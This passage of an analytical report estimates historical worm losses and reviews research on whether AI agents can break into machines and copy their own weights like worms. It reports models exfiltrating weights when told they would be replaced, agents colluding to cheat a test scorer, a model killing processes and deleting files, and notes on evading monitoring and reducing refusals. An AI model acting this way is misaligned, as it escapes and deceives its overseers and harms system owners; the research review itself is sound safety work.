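The estimates for 2017 have a better basis but are still rough. The commonly cited $10 billion for NotPetya came from a former White House adviser, without a public calculation. Crosignani and colleagues' figures for eight victims and their customers add up to $9.1 billion, though the customers' share is uncertain. Those figures exclude Ukraine, which had about 75% of the infections. Halstead and Righetti estimate that including Ukraine, adjusted for its lower incomes, would raise the total to roughly $17 billion.

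Another method gives a much lower estimate. Ukraine's finance minister said NotPetya had cost the country 0.5% of its annual output, or $560 million. That is about $1,100 for each of some 500,000 infected machines. Adjusting this cost per machine for incomes in the other affected countries gives a world total of $2.6 billion.

Halstead and Righetti estimated the losses from WannaCry at $1 billion by extrapolating from those of the English health service. Their upper estimate of $4 billion assumes that each infection cost as much as one of NotPetya's. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* repeats an estimate of $8 billion.

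Victims' losses also differ from society's. If a customer buys from a rival instead, the rival's gain offsets part of the loss. Some of the sales that Beiersdorf lost to NotPetya moved to the next quarter. But dollar totals understate the harm in poorer countries such as Ukraine, where losing a given sum hurts people more.

### Where to draw the line

Worms may already have been catastrophic by some legal definitions. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large AI developers to plan for "catastrophic" risks. It sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. NotPetya cost about $10 billion, and WannaCry about $1 billion.

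The comparison is not exact. The $1 billion refers to property damage in a single incident, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Much of NotPetya's cost was lost business, which might not count as property damage.

OpenAI's threshold of $100 billion is a hundred times higher, and no worm has reached it on any of these estimates, including the inflated $67 billion for MyDoom. Johansmeyer's cut-off is $800 million, partly because smaller events attract too little publicity to leave usable figures. *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* disputes NotPetya's reputation as the costliest cyberattack in history because it ranks only about tenth in Johansmeyer's dataset, though that ranking depends on the doubtful early figures.

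### Restraint by the authors

Most worms were not designed to destroy anything. Halstead and Righetti classify only four of the 17 worms in their version of the dataset as damaging data: ILOVEYOU, SirCam, WannaCry and NotPetya. Sasser gave its author full control of at least half a million machines, which he used only to spread the worm. Conficker's makers could have ordered millions of computers to erase their files, but did not.

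A destructive payload does not guarantee an enormous loss. ILOVEYOU overwrote pictures and scripts on possibly tens of millions of machines, but the computers still worked afterwards, and even mi2g put the cost below $9 billion. NotPetya infected far fewer machines but left them unable to start, and it probably cost at least as much.

Skilled groups may have held back because they feared the consequences. Halstead and Righetti found no case of a criminal group releasing a worm meant to damage as many systems as possible. They accept the view that Conficker spread so widely that it became too risky for its makers to use. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on an American fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic incident.

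States also have reason to be cautious, because a worm can harm the country that released it. NotPetya infected Russian companies, and Halstead and Righetti know of no worm that Russia has released since. Russia may also have preferred to save its best exploits for spying.

Criminals and states that want money can make more from targeted attacks than from a worm. WannaCry earned little, whereas North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

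Fear did not stop students and hobbyists, who released worms regularly until about 2005 even though the police caught several of them. Today most such people lack the skill to build a worm that spreads widely, but AI could weaken that protection.

### Obstacles outside the authors' control

Network congestion is a weak limit on fast worms. It slowed Slammer too late to protect many machines, and a worm that spreads over several hours can avoid it by sending less traffic.

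The number of machines that shared a flaw limited worms more firmly. Slammer could infect only computers that ran one database program. WannaCry's exploit worked on Windows 8 and earlier versions, which ran on about 400 million of the world's 2 billion computers. Microsoft knew of no infected machine running Windows 10.

Still, WannaCry infected only about one in 1,700 of those 400 million computers. Patches and firewalls protected many of the others, but WannaCry had not run out of targets when Marcus Hutchins registered the web address, since the number of infections was apparently growing exponentially.

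Johansmeyer argues that losses have been limited mainly because people can reverse the damage. They can restore a computer from a backup without first clearing roads or rebuilding infrastructure. A 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid cut off 230,000 people for at most six hours. In 2021, Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week because crews had to replace more than 22,000 poles.

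The comparison with natural disasters supports this. Natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion from 1998 to 2021, nearly 14 times as much as the major cyber events in Johansmeyer's data. If those cyber figures are too high, the real gap is wider. The slide deck *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) puts the cost of natural disasters at $635.8 billion for 2024 alone.

Johansmeyer infers that losses seem to have been capped because the damage can be reversed. But some two dozen past events can show typical losses without establishing the largest possible loss. Restoring backups does not recover weeks of lost business, and the backups may fail along with the systems they protect. A Ukrainian official said that NotPetya wiped about 10% of the country's computers and left half of those beyond recovery. Maersk found a usable copy of its most important records only because of a power cut.

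Repair also depends on how many victims need help at once. Maersk needed help from Deloitte and IBM to rebuild its network, and a hundred companies of its size could not all have found such help in the same two weeks.

Cooperation among defenders limited some worms, mainly slow ones. The Conficker Working Group had months to organise, whereas NotPetya infected most of Maersk's computers in seven minutes. Cooperation did more to speed up recovery than to stop the spread, as when ports let Maersk move goods without the usual paperwork. Defenders also learned from earlier attacks, which led Microsoft to start releasing patches on a regular schedule.

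Finally, most infected machines did office work, and people could often manage without them for a while, as Maersk's staff did. A worm that stopped power stations or water supplies would cause far larger indirect losses. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated that a cyberattack that blacked out the northeastern United States would cost between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. Johansmeyer gives such scenarios little credibility because they extrapolate a long way from very little data, but they do describe how a worm could cause $100 billion in losses without infecting an unusually large number of machines.

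### The worst-case worm of 2004

*Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (Bekker, 2004) describes an early attempt by Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson to calculate how much damage a worm could do if these obstacles mostly failed. To help society decide how much to spend on defence, they imagined the worst plausible attack on the United States, one that exploited a flaw in common Windows services.

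In a magazine column, Bradner (2004) wrote that the worm would use different attacks on different manufacturers' computers. On an infected laptop, it would wait until the owner connected to another network, such as one behind a company's firewall, before destroying the laptop. It could infect up to 50 million computers before antivirus companies could react.

The $50 billion estimate works out to about $1,000 per computer, which is low compared with NotPetya's $15,000, though that figure includes knock-on losses. Weaver and Paxson also counted damage to home computers as zero. Stuart Staniford, who had worked with them on the 2002 study of fast worms, thought the damage could be "substantially larger". The mailing-list message gives Weaver and Paxson's range as $52 billion to $103 billion, and the upper end slightly exceeds the catastrophic threshold.

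One objection in the same message was that people already rebuilt their Windows computers a few times a year, so companies had budgeted for the work. This is a fair point when computers fail one at a time, but if 50 million failed in a single morning, repair staff would soon run out of replacements, and many companies would have to stop work while they waited.

Part of the 2004 scenario came true 13 years later, when WannaCry spread through a flaw in a common Windows service. But the scenario assumed more than 200 times as many infections as WannaCry caused.

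### Worse versions of WannaCry and NotPetya

Halstead and Righetti reached their estimate of around $100 billion for worst-case versions of the two 2017 worms by comparing several calculations:

| Scenario | Calculation | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads for another 8 hours | 24 million machines × about $8,700 | $210 billion |
| NotPetya hits every economy as hard as Ukraine's | 0.5% of $81.7 trillion | $408 billion |
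| NotPetya ruins the same share of computers worldwide as in Ukraine | 5% of 2 billion machines × $500 | $50 billion |
| Ransomware worm imagined by Lloyd's | 30 million machines × about $2,800 | $85 billion |

The study lists $25 billion for the third scenario, but its inputs work out to $50 billion. The estimate covers only replacement computers, not lost business, and it may overstate hardware costs because owners can often wipe a disk and reuse the machine, as Maersk did. Both Ukrainian figures come from unverified statements by officials, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such estimates "rather arbitrary".

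The 1.2-hour doubling time in the WannaCry scenario is an unreliable basis for a forecast. The scenario assumes that infections would have kept doubling at this rate without the kill switch, growing about 100-fold from 230,000 machines in eight hours, or 6.7 doublings. At the same rate, a worm that started on one machine would have needed 21 hours to infect 230,000. WannaCry took about seven, so it must have started on many machines at once or grown faster early on.

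If the worm had continued for 13 hours, the same method would give $3.9 trillion of damage and 444 million infections, more than the 400 million machines with a suitable version of Windows. The logistic curve corrects for the limited number of targets, but it slows growth substantially only near the end. With 400 million vulnerable machines, it would still predict about 200 million infections after 13 hours. Patching matters more than this correction, because it had already put many of those machines out of the worm's reach.

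Halstead and Righetti identify a more serious problem, which is that costs may not grow in proportion to infections. Once a worm has infected a tenth of a company's computers, the company may have to close, and further infections then add only the cost of cleaning. Suppose that nine in ten of the 24 million machines belonged to companies that had already shut down, and that each of these cost $350 to clean, the figure Lloyd's uses. The total would fall from $210 billion to about $28 billion:

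**24 million × (0.1 × $8,700 + 0.9 × $350) = $28 billion**

The split is only an illustration, but it shows that a plausible change to one assumption can bring the worst case well below $100 billion.

Lloyd's avoids some of these problems by estimating losses company by company. In its mildest scenario, the worm arrives by email, infects 250,000 companies and typically reaches about 15% of a victim's computers. Business interruption accounts for $50 billion of the loss, cleanup for $8 billion, ransoms for $1 billion and knock-on losses for $26 billion. The 15% figure may be too low, since WannaCry and NotPetya each infected about 90% of the machines at some victims.

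In the most severe scenario, the worm also deletes backups. It infects 613,000 companies and costs $193 billion, compared with 501,000 companies and $159 billion in the middle scenario. The average loss is about $315,000 per company in both, so Lloyd's seems to assign almost no extra cost to losing backups. If Johansmeyer is right that restoring data is what keeps losses small, the most severe scenario should cost considerably more.

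None of these calculations is reliable alone, but they make damage of tens of billions of dollars plausible and do not rule out $100 billion. NotPetya did less damage than that partly because its creators released it through Ukrainian software and did not use EternalBlue to spread it between companies over the internet. WannaCry did less partly because, within hours, a researcher registered a web address that acted as its kill switch. These limits came from choices and chance, so they might not apply to another worm.

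Estimates of damage in the trillions of dollars are much harder to justify, because they require costs to keep rising with every infection while defenders do almost nothing. Computers have also become harder to attack since 2017. For a worm released today, Halstead and Righetti use a damage range of $10 billion to roughly $150 billion.

### Which limits would apply to a self-copying agent

The lack of destructive payloads and the fear of punishment both depended on people's choices. A person who deliberately releases an AI agent faces the same choices, and may be as cautious as Conficker's makers or as careless as ILOVEYOU's author. If an agent starts copying itself on its own initiative, nobody has decided to release it, so the threat of prison cannot prevent the release. Such an agent would have a practical reason not to wreck its hosts, since it would need working computers for inference,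 but it could still steal money or passwords.

People can rebuild a computer after an AI agent attacks it, just as they can after a worm does, because wiping the disk removes the agent's files too. Rebuilding does not return stolen money or make leaked secrets private again, so it protects less against an agent that steals than against one that destroys data. Copies of the agent on other machines could also break into the rebuilt one, as copies of Conficker often did.

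An agent that carried a fixed set of exploits would be limited, as worms were, by how many machines shared the flaws it exploited. Network capacity might limit it more than it limited worms, because the agent would have to copy its weights as well as its code. Manual procedures like those that kept Maersk's containers moving would work equally well against worms and agents, if companies still have staff who know how to use them.

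## Tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves

Slammer could copy itself by sending a single packet. An AI agent has to complete six steps to spread in the same way:

1. Find another machine that can run the model.
2. Gain access to it.
3. Obtain the weights and transfer them.
4. Install the harness and the software for inference.
5. Start the copy and check that it responds.
6. Have the copy repeat the process on another machine.

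METR's agents were unsuccessful in 2023. Researchers have since tested the steps of self-copying separately and then together, and by May 2026 open-weight models had completed every step except the first.

### RepliBench

*RepliBench*, published in April 2025 by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into four abilities an agent would need: obtaining its weights, getting them running on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping control of the computers for long periods. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five leading models on them.

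The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on 9 when only the hardest versions were used. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This is a generous measure, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

The models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread by themselves and get past simple security to copy weights. They struggled to set up copies that would keep running, and none could forge the photographs needed to pass an identity check. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication yet but were improving rapidly.

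According to the announcement of the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a model could pass every task and still fail to combine them. For example, an agent that completes each of five steps 80% of the time would complete all five in about a third of its attempts. Low scores don't prove that a model lacks the ability either, since some models refused tasks after noticing that they were in a simulation, and others claimed to have finished tasks without doing anything. Failing an identity check also wouldn't stop an agent that breaks into computers, as a worm does.

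### The Fudan University studies

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the copying steps together. In their first study, in December 2024, Meta's model copied itself in 50% of ten trials and Alibaba's in 90%, according to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?*

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025) extended the test to 32 models, with ten trials each. The researchers gave each agent a login for an isolated environment on the same server and told it to replicate itself there as a new running instance. The agent had to transfer its code and weights, install the software and start the copy. They left some necessary packages off the installation list so that the agent would have to work out what was missing.

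Eleven models succeeded at least once. Qwen2.5-32B and a version of Mistral Large each succeeded in seven of ten trials, and Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. Ten trials allow only rough estimates. A model that succeeded seven times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and one that never succeeded could still have a true rate of up to a quarter.

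OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on parts of the same task and judged the risk minimal. Pan and colleagues suspect that those tests understated the models' abilities. Their own harness made agents plan three steps ahead and list what they still lacked. If they are right, a developer who tests a model with a poor harness can underestimate it, which makes it harder to use test results to estimate the most harm the model could do.

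One model, Qwen2.5-72B, also copied itself onto machines that the researchers had made less suitable. It stopped other programs that were using the network connections it needed, and deleted files to make room. It had not been told to damage anything. An agent without a destructive payload could therefore still do harm by copying itself, as the Morris worm did.

*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a LessWrong critique of the December study, accepted that agents could copy themselves to other file systems, but argued that researchers should now ask which kinds of self-replication matter. Unlike a worm, the Fudan agents had permission to use the new machine.

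In June 2026, the Fudan group tested whether agents could break into a server, but did not ask them to copy anything (Luo, Dai and colleagues, *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*). The group built 300 target servers, each running one program with a publicly known flaw alongside one or three programs without known flaws. The agents received only the server's address and common security tools. Each agent had three attempts at a server and needed to succeed only once.

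The 19 models gained control of 10.7% to 69.3% of the servers. Gemini 3 Pro did best, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, broke into slightly more than half. Adding more secure programs made little difference. A server counted if an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts, so Gemini's success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 23% to 69%.

Gemini also exploited a flaw that became public three months after its training data ended, using a ready-made exploit from its toolkit. An agent can thus gain the ability to attack new targets without any change to its model, much as WannaCry's makers gained that ability when EternalBlue leaked.

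### The Palisade experiment

In May 2026 Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, combined the break-in and the copying in one test. Each run used two isolated environments on a server with the graphics processors (GPUs) needed for inference. One contained the agent and a set of weights, and the other ran a small web application with a flaw the researchers had planted.

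The tests used four kinds of flaw: a faulty password check, a faulty check on which users had administrator rights, and two flaws that let a visitor's text run, one as code and the other as a database command. The agent received a single prompt with instructions to break into a named target, find the login details stored there and install a copy of the model, harness and prompt. The prompt did not describe the flaw. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a query.

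The table below gives the results for the first target. Air and colleagues' success rates exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model running the agent | Weights copied | Working copies / runs without refusal | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 / 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 / 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 / 31 | 13% | 13% |
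| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 / 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 / 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 / 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 / 36 | 6% | 6% |

Three other models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.5-35B, produced no working copies.

Most failures came after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but obtained the weights in only eight. Qwen3.5-122B gained control in 64% of its runs and produced a working copy in 19%. These failures typically happened because a transfer timed out or the agent reached the limit on how much text it could keep in view. WannaCry's makers had little trouble copying their small program but needed the NSA's exploit to get in. The agents had the opposite difficulty, partly because the experiment's targets were so easy to break into.

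Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both had a 33% success rate, so Air and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4. The comparison is weak because the two models used different harnesses, and the Qwen agent handed the copying to a second agent while GPT-5.4 did everything in one session. With 48 runs, Qwen3.6-27B's true rate could be between about 22% and 47%.

### Chains of copies

To spread like a worm, a copy must make further copies. Air and colleagues tested this by saving the copies that Qwen3.5-122B had made and using them to attack new targets. The success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Summaries of the study therefore give a range of 6% to 19%. The targets had different flaws, so the decline does not show that the copies got worse.

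The reproduction number gives a rough idea of what these rates mean:

**R = attempts each copy makes before someone removes it × success rate per attempt**

A copy needs slightly more than three attempts to replace itself at a success rate of 33%, and about 17 at 6%. Qwen3.5-122B also refused 78% of the runs against the third target. If those refusals count as failures, the rate falls to 6 in 421 and a copy needs about 70 attempts. Someone who released such an agent could reduce refusals by rewording the prompt or retraining the model.

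The researchers also ran a chain across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with one prompt and did not intervene while the chain ran. The agent broke into the second machine, copied its own weights, harness and prompt there, and started the copy, which did the same to the third. Each break-in exploited a different flaw, and the chain reached the fourth machine after 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

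The chain shows that the whole cycle can work beyond a single server, but one successful run isn't enough to estimate a success rate. If each link succeeded 33% of the time, as in the main test, only about one chain in 27 would complete three links without a retry.

### Whose weights the agents copied

The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is the rate at which it broke into the target and installed Qwen there. Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers, and the agents in the experiment had no access to their weights. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* calls the figure a self-replication success rate in a heading, which could suggest that Claude copied itself, but a caption explains that the closed models copied Qwen's weights.

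The next generation in such a chain would therefore run on Qwen, with Qwen's abilities. Claude could start an outbreak with an 81% success rate, but after the first machine the copies would spread at Qwen's lower rate.

Landymore reports in *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned that "a rogue AI" would soon be able to copy its weights to thousands of computers. The experiment gives some support to this warning for open-weight models. In a minority of runs, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models, without being prompted to. But the experiment did not test whether a closed model could get its own weights, which its developer guards.

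### Laboratory targets and real ones

The tests covered different parts of the process:

| Step | RepliBench | Pan and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Air and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a machine | Simulated cloud companies | Supplied | Address supplied | Name supplied |
| Gain access | By renting | Login supplied | Through known flaws | Through planted flaws |
| Obtain weights | Separate tasks | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
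| Install and start a copy | Separate tasks | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
| Repeat | Separate task | Not in the main test | Not tested | Yes |

No agent in these tests searched the internet for a machine it could both break into and run on. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory.

They also concede that their targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw and none of the firewalls or monitoring that a company would normally use, and real web applications rarely store login details where these did. They reply that hacking ability is improving separately, and that their main contribution was to show what an agent can do after it gets in. This is reasonable, since Luo and colleagues found that agents could also exploit known flaws in real software. But the two results can't simply be combined, because an agent may break into a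 server that can't run it.

The absence of defenders is harder to dismiss. A self-copying agent transfers very large files and uses GPUs heavily, and a monitoring system could detect both. Air and colleagues answer that companies often do both for legitimate reasons, and that their agents varied how they transferred files. They also cite a 2024 report that the median company took ten days to detect an intruder, while an agent needed less than an hour to make a copy. However, an intruder who quietly reads files is probably harder to notice than one who occupies a company's most expensive processors.

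Stronger models have narrowed the gap for break-ins in tests. In the AISI test, for example, two OpenAI models broke into a hardened network that had no security staff. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a review published in November, concludes that models can carry out multi-step attacks on networks that nobody is actively defending, but cannot yet complete a whole attack independently against well-defended targets.

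### Copying without being told

Another objection to the experiments is that the researchers told the agents to copy themselves. This matters little if the concern is that a person might release a self-copying agent on purpose, but a great deal if the concern is that an agent might copy itself without being told to.

Pan and colleagues report one case of copying "without explicit instructions". They told an agent in a file that a new version would permanently replace it, then asked it to "try to maintain the system's persistent operation and preserve ongoing processes" during the upgrade. The agent copied itself to another server. The prompt did not mention copying, but making a copy was an obvious way to keep the system running as requested. The case shows that an agent may choose to copy itself as a means to an assigned goal, but not that survival was a goal in itself.

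Air and colleagues cite several other experiments:

- Zhang, Yu, Guo and Shao (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a group of computers that could run extra copies.
- Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that a new model would replace them.
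- Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. When they gave it an opportunity, it tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group.

The researchers gave the model a reason to copy itself and an easy way to do it. On a group of shared computers, starting extra copies can also be a normal response to a heavy workload. The results show that a model can copy itself without a direct order, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

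In 2025 the AI Security Institute suggested that models might remain under human control mainly because they lack the ability to escape, not the motive. Air and colleagues later reported that success on the institute's replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but that the institute saw no spontaneous attempts. This gives some reason to doubt the suggestion, because some attempts might have appeared by then if ability had been the only barrier.

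Air and colleagues accept that current models may have no lasting motive to replicate, but they expect training to produce one. Developers increasingly train agents to pursue goals over long periods, and an agent that stays running and controls more computers is more likely to reach such a goal. This argument is a reason to keep testing, but the institute's tests had not found such a motive.

Some developers have reduced the role of self-replication in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once treated a model's ability to copy itself as a reason to require stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI still studies this ability but no longer uses it to decide whether to release a model.

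### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026, agents broke into real companies' systems during security tests, which provided evidence about their abilities and motives. In the largest case, in July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat.

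The main findings include no case of an agent copying its weights. OpenAI's test had started the agents, and the group grew as more of them found the shared message board. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, and sometimes crashed their own runs, to gather information for the others. This behavior is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to preserve themselves.

Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems, and published its assessment in September. One copy of Claude worked alone in each run, and Anthropic found no evidence that it had any goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic's summary describes no attempt by Claude to copy itself. In the most serious incident, 15 outside systems installed a harmful software package that Claude had published, so the model affected other machines without running on them.

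These incidents weaken the objection that agents can only break into artificial targets. But the models involved belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, and nothing in the published findings suggests that they obtained their own weights. The open-weight models that did copy themselves broke into only simple targets that researchers had prepared. No published test or incident has yet shown an agent both breaking into a defended company and installing its own model there.

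## Model size and computing power as limits on spread

The weights of a capable AI model take up many gigabytes and need more memory than most computers have. Their size limits how fast a self-copying agent can spread and which machines it can run on.

### File size and transfer time

The size of a model file depends on how many parameters the model has (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and how many bits the file uses for each one. A byte is eight bits, so:

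**file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8**

Qwen3.5-122B, the largest model that copied itself in the experiment by Air and colleagues, has 122 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, the formula gives 122 gigabytes (GB), close to the 119 GB that the agents transferred. That transfer was about 295 million times the size of Slammer's 404-byte packet.

Sending 119 GB takes about 2.6 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second and about 16 minutes over one of 1 gigabit per second. On the slower connection, Slammer could have sent some 30,000 copies of itself every second.

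The table applies the formula to other models. Its last row uses a figure from *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), which reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters.

| Model | Size at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Time to send the 8-bit file at 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
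| Llama 3.1-8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | 11 minutes | 1 minute |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | 36 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB | 2.7 hours | 16 minutes |
| 5 trillion parameters | 10,000 GB | 5,000 GB | 2,500 GB | 4.6 days | 11 hours |

Developers often release weights at 16 bits per parameter, and users compress them by rounding each number to 8 or 4 bits, which is called *quantisation*. Rounding to 8 bits usually has little effect on what a model can do, rounding to 4 bits has somewhat more, and below that errors tend to increase quickly. Small losses matter more to a self-copying agent than to a chatbot because the agent has to get a long series of steps right. If a task has 50 steps and compression lowers the success rate of each from 99% to 98%, the chance of finishing falls from 61% to 36%.

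Choosing a smaller model saves more space but usually sacrifices more ability. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap home computer with 4 GB of memory. At 4 bits the file was 768 megabytes, more than the formula gives, probably because such files keep some weights at higher precision. The model followed Saxton's three rules, but it also switched on a garage light that did not exist. TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?* reports that an even smaller model, with 28.9 million parameters, runs on a chip that costs less than $10, but it only writes simple stories.

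### Machines that can run a model

A model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the computer has to read a large share of the model's weights, so it needs enough memory to hold them and a processor that can read them quickly. GPUs read them much faster than ordinary processors.

Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B on two H100s, GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Renting the pair cost $5 to $8 an hour. The smaller Qwen models needed one A100, an older GPU that cost $1 to $2 an hour. A model with 5 trillion parameters would need 63 H100s just to hold its weights at 8 bits each.

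Air and colleagues describe the share of internet-facing servers with suitable GPUs as "still small", but give no count. The number of these servers that an agent could break into is also unknown, and it would limit the size of an outbreak more than its speed. Suppose 10,000 servers have both suitable GPUs and a flaw the agent can exploit. About one internet address in 430,000 would then belong to a target. A copy probing at Code Red's rate of 11 addresses a second would need about 11 hours to find one, while a copy probing as fast as Slammer would need less than two minutes. At either speed, the outbreak could not grow beyond 10,000 servers.

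Smaller models could run on many more machines. Air and colleagues note that the two smaller Qwen models that copied themselves are small enough for a high-end consumer graphics card. The newsletter *Newsroom Test* reports that Google's Gemma 4 12B, with 12 billion parameters, runs on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and no GPU. More capable models tend to be larger, so a weaker agent might spread to far more machines than a stronger one. This is a problem for the claim that a system's capability limits the harm it can do.

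### One model on fifteen TV boxes

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman reported running a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 Android TV boxes to test how cheap the hardware could be. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory.

No single box could hold the model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, which would take up 13 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. The researchers compressed it and split it into 15 parts, so that at 4 bits each box would hold less than 1 GB. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each box handled two of them, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. Each box passed its result to the next, and the last one produced the token. This was repeated for every token, so the boxes spent most of their time waiting.

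The group produced 0.39 tokens a second. An agent that needs 1,000 tokens to plan and write its next action would take

**1,000 / 0.39 = 2,564 seconds, or about 43 minutes**

for that one step. A person who wanted to chat with the model would find this useless, but an agent that runs unnoticed for months might not need to be faster.

The boxes shared a local network, but boxes in different homes would have to send each result over the internet. Adding 50 milliseconds for each of the 15 transfers would lower the speed only to about 0.30 tokens a second, because the boxes' calculations take much longer than the added delay. Unreliable boxes would be a bigger problem. If people switched off each box once a day on average, about a third of the 43-minute steps would lose at least one box. The agent would then need spare boxes that held the same layers.

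Botnets give some idea of how many such devices an agent could take over. Kimwolf, a botnet of mainly TV boxes and cheap routers, had more than 2 million devices at its peak. At 15 devices per copy, 2 million devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The true number would be lower because many routers have much less memory than the TV boxes.

Together, the copies would have little computing power. 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), another Chinese account, puts the total at the equivalent of about 40 H100s. At the prices that Air and colleagues quote, anyone could rent that for $100 to $160 an hour, so an attacker who only wanted computing power would have no reason to hijack 2 million TV boxes. The advantage of the boxes is that no hosting company could switch them all off.

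### Spreading across simulated devices

The researchers set up the TV boxes themselves. In separate experiments they tested whether a model could do this work.

In one test, researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B to install another model, Llama 3.1-8B, on nine kinds of hardware, including a small circuit board, a Mac and a PC with a powerful graphics card. It succeeded on eight, whereas the Morris worm could run on only two kinds of computer.

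The researchers also gave each new agent the previous agent's code and notes. Over six generations, the success rate for this set-up task rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Letting the small models query a stronger model made little difference, because they often failed to produce useful queries.

The main test of spread used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, on a network closed off from the internet. The researchers put a worm controlled by GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, on one machine and told it to find the others and set up a working model on each. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence.

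Zhou and Freeman treat this result as an upper bound because they had left each device's debugging connection open without a password, so the agent did not need to find a flaw or guess a login. The agent also ran on GLM-5.2 but installed copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a weaker model. Claude likewise installed a weaker model, Qwen, in the Palisade experiment.

Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not show what its title suggested. According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the researchers had told the agents to spread, and that the target machines were open. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), other critics pointed out that the controlling model ran elsewhere.

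A serious objection is that an infected TV box controlled by GLM-5.2 still depends on the large server that runs the model. Zhou and Freeman accept part of this criticism, writing in a passage that Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." They have not shown the complete cycle on real TV boxes.

### A doubling time of days and a forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman expect that an agent running on such devices would need days to double its numbers. They estimated that Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to set up one new copy, based on the speed of the real boxes and the computing that a set-up requires. This excludes the time needed to find and break into the new devices.

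If the number of copies doubled every two days, one copy would become 133,000 after about 17 doublings, or five weeks. Slammer's published doubling time of 8.5 seconds was about 20,000 times shorter. Owners and internet providers could do a lot to slow the spread in five weeks, but Conficker's history suggests that many owners would not notice the infection or would ignore a warning.

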